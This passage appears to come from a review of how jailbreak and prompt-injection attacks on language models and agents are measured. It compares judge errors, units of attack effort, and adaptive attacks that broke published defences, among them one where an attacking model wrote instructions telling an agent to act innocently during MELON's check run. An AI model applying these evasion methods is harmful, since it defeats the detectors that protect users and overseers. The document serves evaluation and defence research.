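Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm proposed a stricter rule, which counts an attack on a request as a success only if the judge returns a harmful verdict *k* times out of *k*. They tested it with four attacks, five open models and two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of a single one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. The ASR of PAIR, a prompt-rewriting attack, fell from 96% to 80%.

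The reduction came entirely from randomness in the judge. With the judge's temperature at zero, the ten-verdict rule changed nothing. With the rule in place, raising that temperature from 0 to 1 reduced one attack's ASR from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction describes this drop as an increase, saying that a higher judge temperature "inflates" the ASR by up to 54 points. Some of the tests used only 10 requests, so a single changed verdict would move their ASR by 10 points.

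The rule therefore removes answers on which the judge's verdict varies, but not consistent errors. A judge that always mistakes a quoted phrase for compliance will make the same error ten times. The rule also discards real successes. If the judge labels a certain harmful answer correctly 95% of the time, the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. *SecOPD* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, acknowledges this drawback of its own rule, which requires all six verdicts from two judge models to be harmful. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, or taking a majority vote, would reduce the randomness without such a strong bias towards finding the model safe.

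Monteuuis and colleagues also apply the idea to the model under attack. In one version, they accept an attack prompt only if it draws a harmful answer every time they send it, arguing that a reliable prompt is more dangerous than one that works once by luck. This is true, but a lucky success can still do harm. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The chance of succeeding all ten times is one in ten billion, so a test that requires consistency would rate this model as safe.

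The choice between the two numbers depends largely on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A criminal who asks for malicious code can run it to see if it works, and one who plants a prompt injection finds out when the stolen data arrives. For them, one success in ten attempts is enough. Someone without training who asks how to make a poison can't easily tell a correct answer from nine plausible wrong ones, so reliability matters more. A consistency rate is useful as an extra figure, but testers who use it in place of ASR@*K* will understate the risk from attackers who can recognise a success.

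Testers can also require an attack to work across different requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested current models for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. They tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on four models. To pass the first screen, a combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain. It then had to succeed on half of 24 new requests, and finally on 75% of all 72.

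Testing attacks on new requests protects well against chance scoring errors. On 600 answers that people had labelled, the leaderboard's judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers overall and 7.6% of those in the chemical domain. If no attack worked, independent errors at the 7.6% rate would still let about 11 of the 6,000 chemical tests pass the first screen, but practically none would pass the second.

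The high threshold also hides real jailbreaks. The judge missed 23.6% of harmful answers overall and 33% in biology. If its misses were spread evenly, a biological jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and fall below the threshold. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted, but they found similar error rates across models and don't expect the ranking to change. Error rates that differed between models would have undermined the comparison, as Chouldechova and colleagues warn.

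### What testers should report

Gao recommends that every paper name its judge, report the judge's precision and recall on human-labelled answers from the same data, and multiply the ASR by the precision. This correction suits a test with one answer per request. It can be inaccurate when a test makes many attempts, because a request may have dozens of flagged answers and only one needs to be real for the attack to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise testers to validate the judge over the whole procedure, including the selection of the best answer.

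The standard correction for judge errors shows how much this matters. If *q* is the share of requests that the judge counts as broken, *F* the chance that it counts an unbroken request as broken, and *T* the chance that it counts a broken one correctly, then:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{q - F}{T - F}$$

Suppose *q* is 70%, *T* is 95%, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers. If the errors are independent, *F* is about 39% over 100 attempts, and the corrected ASR is 55%. A tester who used 0.5% as *F* would get 74%, which is higher than the uncorrected 70%.

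Testers can estimate *F* directly by giving the judge 100 known harmless answers per request. A simpler check is to read the answer that made each request count as broken, which is at most 50 answers for a test with 50 requests. If that answer is harmless, another answer may still have broken the request, so Schwinn and colleagues advise collecting several flagged answers per request. When only 20% of flags are correct, testers need 14 flagged answers to have a 95% chance that at least one is really harmful, and more if the errors cluster on certain requests. They also need to read a sample of the answers the judge passed to learn about the failures it missed.

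Testers of AI agents can often check what happened without relying on a judge, for example by looking at whether the agent deleted a file. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) compared its two judges with records of what agents had done and found 94% and 98% agreement. In every disagreement, the judge had reported a successful attack that had not taken effect. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for them, reports a lower bound based on violations that software can verify, alongside an estimate that adds the judge's verdicts. It separately reports the rate corrected for judge errors, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the judge.

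## In what unit should attack effort be counted?

Two attacks that each draw ten answers from a model can take very different amounts of effort. One may send ten ready-made messages, while the other may run a second language model dozens of times to write each message, or test thousands of candidate texts on a private copy of the target. Researchers have measured attack effort in calls to the target, calls to an attacking model, computation, tokens, money and time. An attack that takes little effort by one of these measures can take a lot by another, so the choice of unit can decide which attack looks best and which model looks safest.

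### Calls to the target

A target call is one response generated by the system under attack. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks on models with hidden internals should be compared by target calls. Every such attack has to query the target, while only some use a second model, and testers can count the calls exactly. Real attackers also have a limited supply of calls, because providers restrict how fast a customer can send requests and may suspend suspicious accounts.

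They re-ran 11 published attacks under the same limits of up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Refusals, blocked responses and warm-up responses all counted as calls, and a batch of five responses counted as five. An attack stopped at the first answer that the judge, Meta's Llama Guard 4, flagged as harmful.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with 200 requests from HarmBench, the winner depended on the limit. TAP, in which an attacking model grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak ones, led Best-of-N, the attack that makes random changes to letters, by 60.5% to 43.5% at 5 calls. At 100 calls, TAP trailed by 91.5% to 96.0%. The later gap amounts to only 9 requests, and He and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences at a single limit. Averages over five models and the 100 requests of another collection, JailbreakBench, show the same reversal:

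| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Among the eight attacks in this ranking, PAIR came last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100.

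*TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks spread over several messages, combines success and effort into one number by dividing the average effort per request by the attack success rate (ASR). Applied to He and colleagues' HarmBench results, this gives 32 target calls per success for TAP on GPT-4o and 118 for Best-of-N. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it gives 381 for TAP and 86 for Best-of-N. These figures depend on the limit of 100 calls, because each failed request counts as 100 calls.

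### What target calls leave out

ReNeLLM did so well partly because it does most of its computation before it contacts the target. An attacking model rewrites the request, and a filter checks that the new version is still harmful. If it isn't, the attacking model tries again. To reach a 60% ASR on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed a limit of only one target call but averaged 17.5 calls to the attacking model per request. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls but averaged 7.1 attacker calls. ReNeLLM would therefore suit someone whose account is closely watched but who can run an attacking model at home for free. He et al. report attacker calls separately from target calls because they see no fixed way to convert one into the other, but neither count includes the filter's calls.

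Counting tokens can change the comparison again. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which ran attacks with the settings from their original papers, found that PAIR used far more tokens per query than ReNeLLM. ReNeLLM can therefore look high-effort when counted in attacker calls but low-effort when counted in tokens. However, the two studies used different settings, and tokens per query isn't the same as tokens per success.

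None of these counts include human preparation. CodeAttack hides requests in programming tasks, using eight templates that people wrote in advance. One template had an ASR of 62% on Llama-3.1-8B with a single call and no attacking model. There is no record of how many hours and failed drafts went into that template, and He and colleagues list the work of developing templates among the things their protocol doesn't capture.

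### Counting calls as a risk of detection

Each call also gives the provider a chance to notice the attack. For this reason, Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reduce the credit for successes that took many steps. If *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *K* is the number of extra steps and *N* is the maximum allowed, a request scores:

$$\max\left\{0,\; S - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

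Averaging these scores gives a discounted ASR. The reasoning is sound, but the formula doesn't measure detection. Menon and Cheng chose the penalty of 0.2, and *N* was 20 for PAIR but 250 for GCG, so a success at the end of either search lost about the same credit. Their PAIR runs used all 20 steps, and PAIR's discounted score was exactly 80% of its ordinary ASR on all three models tested, so the new metric added only the chosen penalty. GCG needs the model's weights, so an attacker can run the whole search on a private copy that no provider monitors.

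A measured detection rate would be more informative. Suppose each call has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the account is closed, but would almost certainly succeed with unlimited calls. Opening new accounts would raise the attacker's chance above 9%.

### Total computation

Cryptographers have long rated a system by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks and measures effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Unlike minutes, FLOPs don't depend on how fast the hardware is.

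Running a language model with *N* parameters over *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* FLOPs. With the subscripts *M* for the target model, *A* for the attacking model and *J* for the judge, one step of each of their three attacks costs:

$$c_{\text{templates}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{templates}} + 2N_A L_A$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128 + 3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

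The template attack, JailBroken, picks one of eight ready-made disguises at random, so it needs compute only for the target's answer and the judge's verdict. PAIR also needs compute to run an attacking model. GCG tries 128 candidate texts per step, and calculating which changes might help takes about as much compute as trying three more. On a model with 7 billion parameters, a 250-token answer takes about 3.5 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs). With 100-token candidates, one step of GCG's search before that answer takes about 183 TFLOPs, or about 50 times as much, but a count of target calls would include only the answer.

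They then plot a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeds at each level of average computation per request. They use the curve to find the compute to 50% risk, the level at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests. If it never does, they record infinity. They tested ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters and allowed each attack ten steps.

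This infinite value means only that the attack didn't succeed within ten steps, and it might have succeeded at step 11. For GCG, ten steps test 1,280 candidates, about 0.5% of the 256,000 tested in the original version of the attack.

Computation is also a poor unit for comparing attacks on models of different sizes. When the target grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the compute GCG needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold, from 20 to 400 TFLOPs. But each step takes more compute on a larger model, so much of the increase would have appeared even if the attack had succeeded at the same step on both models. The larger model was somewhat harder to attack, since GCG's ASR after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. The template attack's ASR fell only from 99% to 94%.

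When attacks use little compute and the target model is small, most of the computation goes to the judge. The 0.5-billion-parameter model needs only about 0.25 TFLOPs to write an answer, but its reported compute to 50% risk under the template attack is 8.2 TFLOPs. An attacker who reads the answers in person doesn't need a judge model. The absolute figures are also doubtful. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reportedly reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict, so each verdict should take about 32 TFLOPs, which is more than several of the reported totals.

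He et al. object to counting attack effort in FLOPs because outsiders don't know how much computation a closed model uses. Testers could estimate it, but the provider runs the model, and the attacker pays only the provider's price. For closed models, FLOPs are a reasonable measure only of the work attackers do on their own machines.

### How the choice of attack changes the verdict on safety training

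Among the models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested were Qwen3-4B and a version with additional safety training, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL:

| Attack | ASR before → after training | TFLOPs to 50% risk, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% → 67% | not reached → 189 |
| PAIR | 98% → 75% | 31 → 45 |
| Templates | 86% → 83% | 21 → 25 |

A tester who ran only GCG would conclude that the training had made the model much less safe, while one who ran only PAIR would call it a success. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language attacks and didn't prepare the model for GCG's strange strings of tokens. The compute budget also matters. With little computation, PAIR did better against the safety-trained version, and the order switched only as computation increased.

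An attacker can choose whichever method works best. The highest ASR among the three attacks fell from 98% to 83%, and the least computation needed to reach 50% risk rose by about 16%, so the training helped slightly against someone who picks a single attack from this list. Someone who combines all three might break more requests, but the table doesn't show how many. The protection was also uneven, since the template attack needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests.

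### An earlier threat model with a fluency limit

A threat model first proposed in 2024 combined computation with a limit on how improbable an attacker's text may be. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) based this limit on how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The researchers rejected any prompt containing a stretch of eight tokens that was too improbable by these counts, and set the threshold to let 99.9% of normal text through. They also reported each attack's total FLOPs.

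The filter stopped the standard versions of GCG and of PRS, an attack that makes random substitutions in a string of tokens. After the researchers adapted PRS to the filter, its average ASR over ten models was 82%, compared with 89% without the filter. PAIR produces readable prompts without any adaptation, but its average ASR was only 13%.

Boreiko and colleagues also tried a filter that used the target model itself to judge how natural a prompt was. On 50 requests to Llama 2-7B, each filter reduced the ASR of adapted PRS from 90% to 62%. Getting past the model-based filter took about 4.5 times as much computation. They warn that this could give a false sense of robustness, because researchers may run out of computing power before they find the jailbreaks. Ehghaghi and colleagues consider making attacks require more resources a legitimate goal of defence. The disagreement depends on how strong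 an attacker one assumes.

### Conversations

In an attack that runs over several turns, testers have to limit the number of messages, retries and fresh starts. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five such attacks on 159 requests. In the ample setting, each attack kept its original configuration and had up to 50 interactions with the target. In the limited setting, it had 10 interactions, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. These are the success rates on OpenAI's GPT-5:

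| Attack | Ample budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

With the smaller budget and three judges, Crescendo moved from last place to second and X-Teaming from third to first. Crescendo, which leads the target gradually from harmless questions to the harmful one, did almost as well without the extra budget. The judges mattered even more than the budget for Foot-in-the-Door, which builds from small requests to larger ones.

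The limited setting favors some methods over others. X-Teaming tries different plans and ActorBreaker switches between invented characters, so banning restarts disables part of each method. The ten interactions could also have been split into two conversations of five turns each. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore show that the budget matters a great deal, but not which attack makes the best use of ten interactions.

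Counting interactions also hides how much text the model processes. If each exchange adds 300 tokens and the model rereads the whole conversation every time, it processes 16,500 tokens over ten turns, compared with 3,000 over ten separate exchanges. Providers can store and reuse some of the earlier computation, so the actual difference in computation may be smaller.

### Time to the first success

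Clock time is easy to understand but hard to compare between laboratories, because a faster graphics card would shorten an attack without making the model easier to break. The attack BEAST normally stops after one minute, but Boreiko and colleagues replaced this rule in their study because it made the comparison unfair. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, running GCG on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, while the other attacks took an hour or less.

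*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) counts attack effort in strategies tried. In its test, an attacking model adopts a harmless-looking persona and leads an AI agent step by step through a harmful task, using up to ten strategies per task and up to ten turns per strategy. The paper's discovery curve is ASR@*K* with each strategy counted as one attempt. Its new contribution is to treat the curve as survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, with the number of strategies tried as the measure of time.

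An attack run that hasn't succeeded when the budget runs out is what statisticians call right-censored, like a patient who is still alive when a study ends. If ten strategies have failed, the first success might come with the 11th, with the 1,000th or never. Averaging only the successful runs would make the model look easier to break than it is.

Censoring makes the most difference when runs stop at different points. Suppose testers attack 100 tasks and succeed on 40 within five strategies. They then run out of money for 30 of the remaining 60 tasks and succeed on 10 of the other 30 by the tenth strategy. If they count the abandoned runs as failures, the success rate is 50%. If they drop those runs, it is 71%. The Kaplan-Meier method, which Talokar and colleagues use, counts each run for as long as it lasted. Sixty of the 100 runs had not succeeded after five strategies, and 20 of the 30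 that continued had not succeeded after ten, so the estimated success rate is 1 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 60%.

This estimate assumes that the abandoned tasks were no harder or easier than the others. It would be too high if testers had given up on tasks that looked hopeless. An account closure shouldn't be treated as ordinary censoring, because it may mean the defence worked. In Talokar and colleagues' own experiment, every unsuccessful run got all ten strategies, so the Kaplan-Meier curve is the same as the plain share of tasks broken by each point.

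They summarise the curve by adding up its ten values. If a model breaks on 60% of tasks at the first strategy and on no more after that, the sum is 6. If the same 60% break only at the tenth strategy, the sum is 0.6, although the final ASR is 60% in both cases.

Survival analysis can also compare conditions while accounting for differences in task difficulty. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy works if all earlier ones have failed. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard in English on the same task (95% confidence interval). For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08 times the hazard in English. The strategy is still a coarse unit, because a success on the third one may have taken as many as 30 turns.

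### Money and the reuse of an attack

Timm and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. In July 2026, the estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those models the leaderboard gives only a lower bound on the cost.

These prices assume that the attacker already has the testers' software, and they don't account for an expert's skill. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 of 1,000 and 231 of 500. An expert would need to test far fewer combinations per success, but the expert's pay would add to the cost. Timm and colleagues consider their dollar figures a guide to relative difficulty rather than a price for every attacker.

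Money makes it easy to account for reuse. If finding a jailbreak costs *F*, each later call costs *v* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacker obtains *n* harmful answers with it, then:

$$\text{cost per harmful answer} = \frac{F}{n} + \frac{v}{p}$$

A $58 search adds about 6 cents per answer when spread over 1,000 answers. The size of *n* depends partly on how long the jailbreak keeps working, and Timm and colleagues note that providers patch prompts that circulate widely.

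Reusing a jailbreak across requests creates a problem for any test that sets a budget per request. Suppose an attacker needs 5,000 target calls to find a universal jailbreak and one more call for each request. The attack then averages 101 calls per request over 50 requests, but only two over 5,000. A limit of 100 calls per request would exclude this attack from the small test and allow it in the large one. *TRACE* notes that the number of requests cancels out of its cost per success, but this is true only if the attacker runs a separate search for each request.

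An attacker may also do the compute-heavy part of an attack on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and sent them to Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate soon levelled off as optimisation on the small model continued. A count of target calls leaves out this optimisation. A count of FLOPs includes it, but counts it in full each time the attacker reuses the strings unless the tester divides it across those uses.

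### Which unit fits which claim

Researchers who claim that one attack on a hosted model is more efficient than another should plot each attack's success rate against the number of calls to the target model, using the same judge for both. If the curves cross, neither attack is better at every call budget. They should also report attacker calls and tokens. Researchers who claim that monitoring will stop attackers should likewise report the number of target calls, along with a measured detection rate per call.

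The number of calls to the target is a poor measure of how hard an open-weight model is to break, because attackers can run the model privately as often as they like. Computation is a better unit for these models, as long as testers count the judge's computation separately from the attacker's. If they want to know whether a larger model is safer, they should also report the number of steps, because each step takes more FLOPs on a larger model even if that model is no safer.

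Claims about what a criminal could afford should be stated in money. They should separate the cost of finding an attack from the cost of each use, and state the tools and skills assumed. Clock time is most useful when people carry out the attack, because their hours are often the main expense. For automated attacks, clock times are comparable only on the same hardware.

Testers don't have to commit to a single unit during the test if they log the model, token count, price, time and verdict for every call. Other researchers can then recalculate the result in most of these units. Testers should also log the preparation, including failed drafts and calls to other models.

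## What happened when published defences faced stronger attackers?

Researchers who publish a defence normally run the first attacks on it themselves. When others later attacked the same defences harder, most failed, many of them completely. This happened with image classifiers between 2017 and 2020, and has happened again with language models since 2025.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but which a classifier mislabels. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten methods for detecting such images. They started with a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their inventors believed. Then they tailored the attack to each detector and evaded all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten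 digits under the first attack, but the tailored attack succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger.

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven hid or scrambled the gradient. Ordinary attacks failed against these defences because they had no usable gradient to follow, although small changes to an image could still fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues replaced the unusable steps in the defences with smooth approximations and averaged over any random steps. This broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Comparing the gradient attack with random guessing could have revealed the problem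 in the original tests. If random guessing finds a misclassified image where the gradient attack finds none, the attack isn't working properly, and its failure isn't evidence that the defence works.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. Some of the original tests had reused, unchanged, an attack that broke an earlier defence. In others, the attack maximised a quantity that didn't reliably lead to a wrong label, so even a perfect search could fail. The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools; the original tests had mostly lacked careful thought about the particular defence.

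Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered images that an attack keeps generating, remained effective in the 2018 study. The best version still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly under attack, which was consistent with its inventors' claims. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the method is still effective, but it scales poorly to larger models, doesn't protect against other kinds of alteration, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

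### Twelve defences for language models

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates (ASRs) above 50%. Nasr and colleagues followed in October 2025 with a larger study, which they presented at USENIX Security in 2026. It covered twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally been reported to have ASRs near zero.

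They used four families of attack, which needed different access to the target:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose each token.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. Against several defences, the reward depended on the probabilities that the target assigned to the desired answer.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. It sees the target's outputs and, when a detector guards the target, the detector's confidence score.
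- Human contestants wrote attacks by hand and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

For seven of the defences, the search attack ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle email, travel bookings and similar tasks. The table compares the search attack's results with those of a fixed attack included in the benchmark.

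| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
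| PIGuard (detector) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Any of these defences would therefore have got a perfect score against that attack on that model, even if the defence had no effect.

Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% is close to the best case across the four models they tested, and comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a Llama model with extra training against prompt injection. The search attack reached 99% on the same setup. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack already got past Spotlighting in 28% of scenarios.

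MetaSecAlign, itself one of the twelve defences, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. A reinforcement learning attack broke Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, on every HarmBench request. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ, another training method, and reached 98% against RPO, an optimised defensive prompt. A gradient attack on RPO reached 96%. The attack on Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text, evaded detection every time and got the target to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy.

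PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but it also lowered the Gemini agent's completion rate on normal tasks from 74% to 39%.

### The contest between people and search

The human attacks came from a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants beat every challenge. In the defended challenges, the share of successful submissions ranged from 0.0% to 43.7%, so contestants beat some of them only after many failed submissions.

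In 29 scenarios, the contestants and the search attack faced the same defence and model. In each one, at least one contestant succeeded, while search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. But this compares the best result from what may have been hundreds of people with a single run of the search, whose results vary a lot from run to run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than search, and the other two did worse than search. So although the contest is good evidence that the defences could be beaten, it is weak evidence that a typical skilled person is a better attacker than search.

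### Which change did the work?

The stronger tests differed from the original ones in several ways at once. The attackers had more computing power, built their attacks for the particular target, sometimes knew how the defence worked, and got feedback from it. A few experiments help separate the effects of these differences.

#### More attempts and more computing

The search attack could send 800 queries per scenario but rarely needed that many. When it succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, it was between 38 and 110. The attack generates eight candidates per round, so the median of 14 queries against Spotlighting on Gemini means that about half of the successes came within the first two rounds and didn't depend on a large number of queries. Query counts leave out some of the attacker's effort, however, because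 a large model with its maximum thinking budget wrote each set of candidates.

The reinforcement learning attack took more attempts. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample and updated its weights along the way. Against Data Sentinel, the model scored poorly at first, then found a few partly successful attacks and improved suddenly. Evaluators with a much smaller training budget might have stopped before that point and reported that the defence worked.

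#### Fitting the attack to the target

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the effect of tailoring attacks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment to develop new attacks, then tried them on the rest. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the testers hadn't used to develop them.

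The gain of 70 percentage points is good evidence for tailoring because the testers fitted the attacks only to the model and its general setting, and couldn't adjust them to the tasks that counted. In another experiment, CAISI tried each of five attack goals 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Because the rate stayed well below 100%, the agent must have resisted some attacks almost every time, and an attacker needs a different attack for those cases.

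The result of reusing an attack also depends on which model it was developed against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* examines the public Gray Swan contest, in which every model was successfully attacked. Attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testing a newer model with old attacks developed against weak models is therefore likely to make it look safer than it is.

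#### Knowing how the defence works

MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material, so MELON flags an injection.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack got past MELON in 23% of scenarios. The search attack reached 76% without any information about how MELON works, because it happened to find attacks that took effect only in the first run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacking model the MELON paper and implementation details. The model soon began writing conditional instructions that told the agent to behave innocently if it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

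Search with feedback thus raised the attack success rate by 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the design raised it by another 19. Search succeeded in 100% of scenarios without any defence, so MELON lowered the success rate by 24 points against an attacker who didn't know its design, but by only 5 points against one who did. Most of MELON's protection therefore depended on secrecy. Knowledge of the design probably matters less for a defence such as Prompt Sandwiching, which has no hidden mechanism to work around.

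#### Feedback from failed attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers earlier rounds, but the target does not. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both parts, for 945 contests in total. Attacks on the three targets succeeded in 0%, 0% and 1.0% of contests in the first round, and in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% within 15 rounds. The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for the same design. A broader definition of success in the later version would raise the total from 108 successes to 152.

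These rates alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, which is close to Gemini's 16.8%. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment on three scenarios, giving all attackers 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies, and in none of 36 when they could see neither.

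The difference is too large to be chance, but studying the target's replies may not explain all of it. An attacker that can't see its own earlier attempts may keep sending nearly the same message, so some of the benefit could come from trying something new. The first-round rates are also low partly because the researchers revised scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds.

Testers can also change the result considerably by choosing whether the target has memory. In another control, the success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the target could remember the earlier rounds.

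#### The ability of the attacking model

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, kept the method and the number of attempts the same but changed the model that ran the attack. Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. These are the success rates within 150 queries on 100 scenarios:

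| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

A tester with only the two weaker attackers would have reported that no attack worked against Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon was both attacker and target, the success rate was 13% at 150 queries and 34% at the full budget of 320. If the attempts had been independent, with a fixed chance of success for each scenario, the rate could have grown at most in proportion to the number of queries, to about 28%. The faster growth suggests that the agents learned from earlier attempts, although 100 scenarios are too few to be sure. The query budget therefore still matters a great deal for a robust target, unlike for the defences that failed within two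 rounds.

The attackers also learned from one scenario to the next. In one setting, Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios without any stored strategies, and in 95% when it could keep a record of strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. The limit was 150 queries per scenario in both cases.

Kurakin and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. For their tests, they switched off the company's defences outside the model. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure. A model that follows such an instruction might still refuse to send an attacker a password, so the attack success rates may be higher than they would be for harmful goals.

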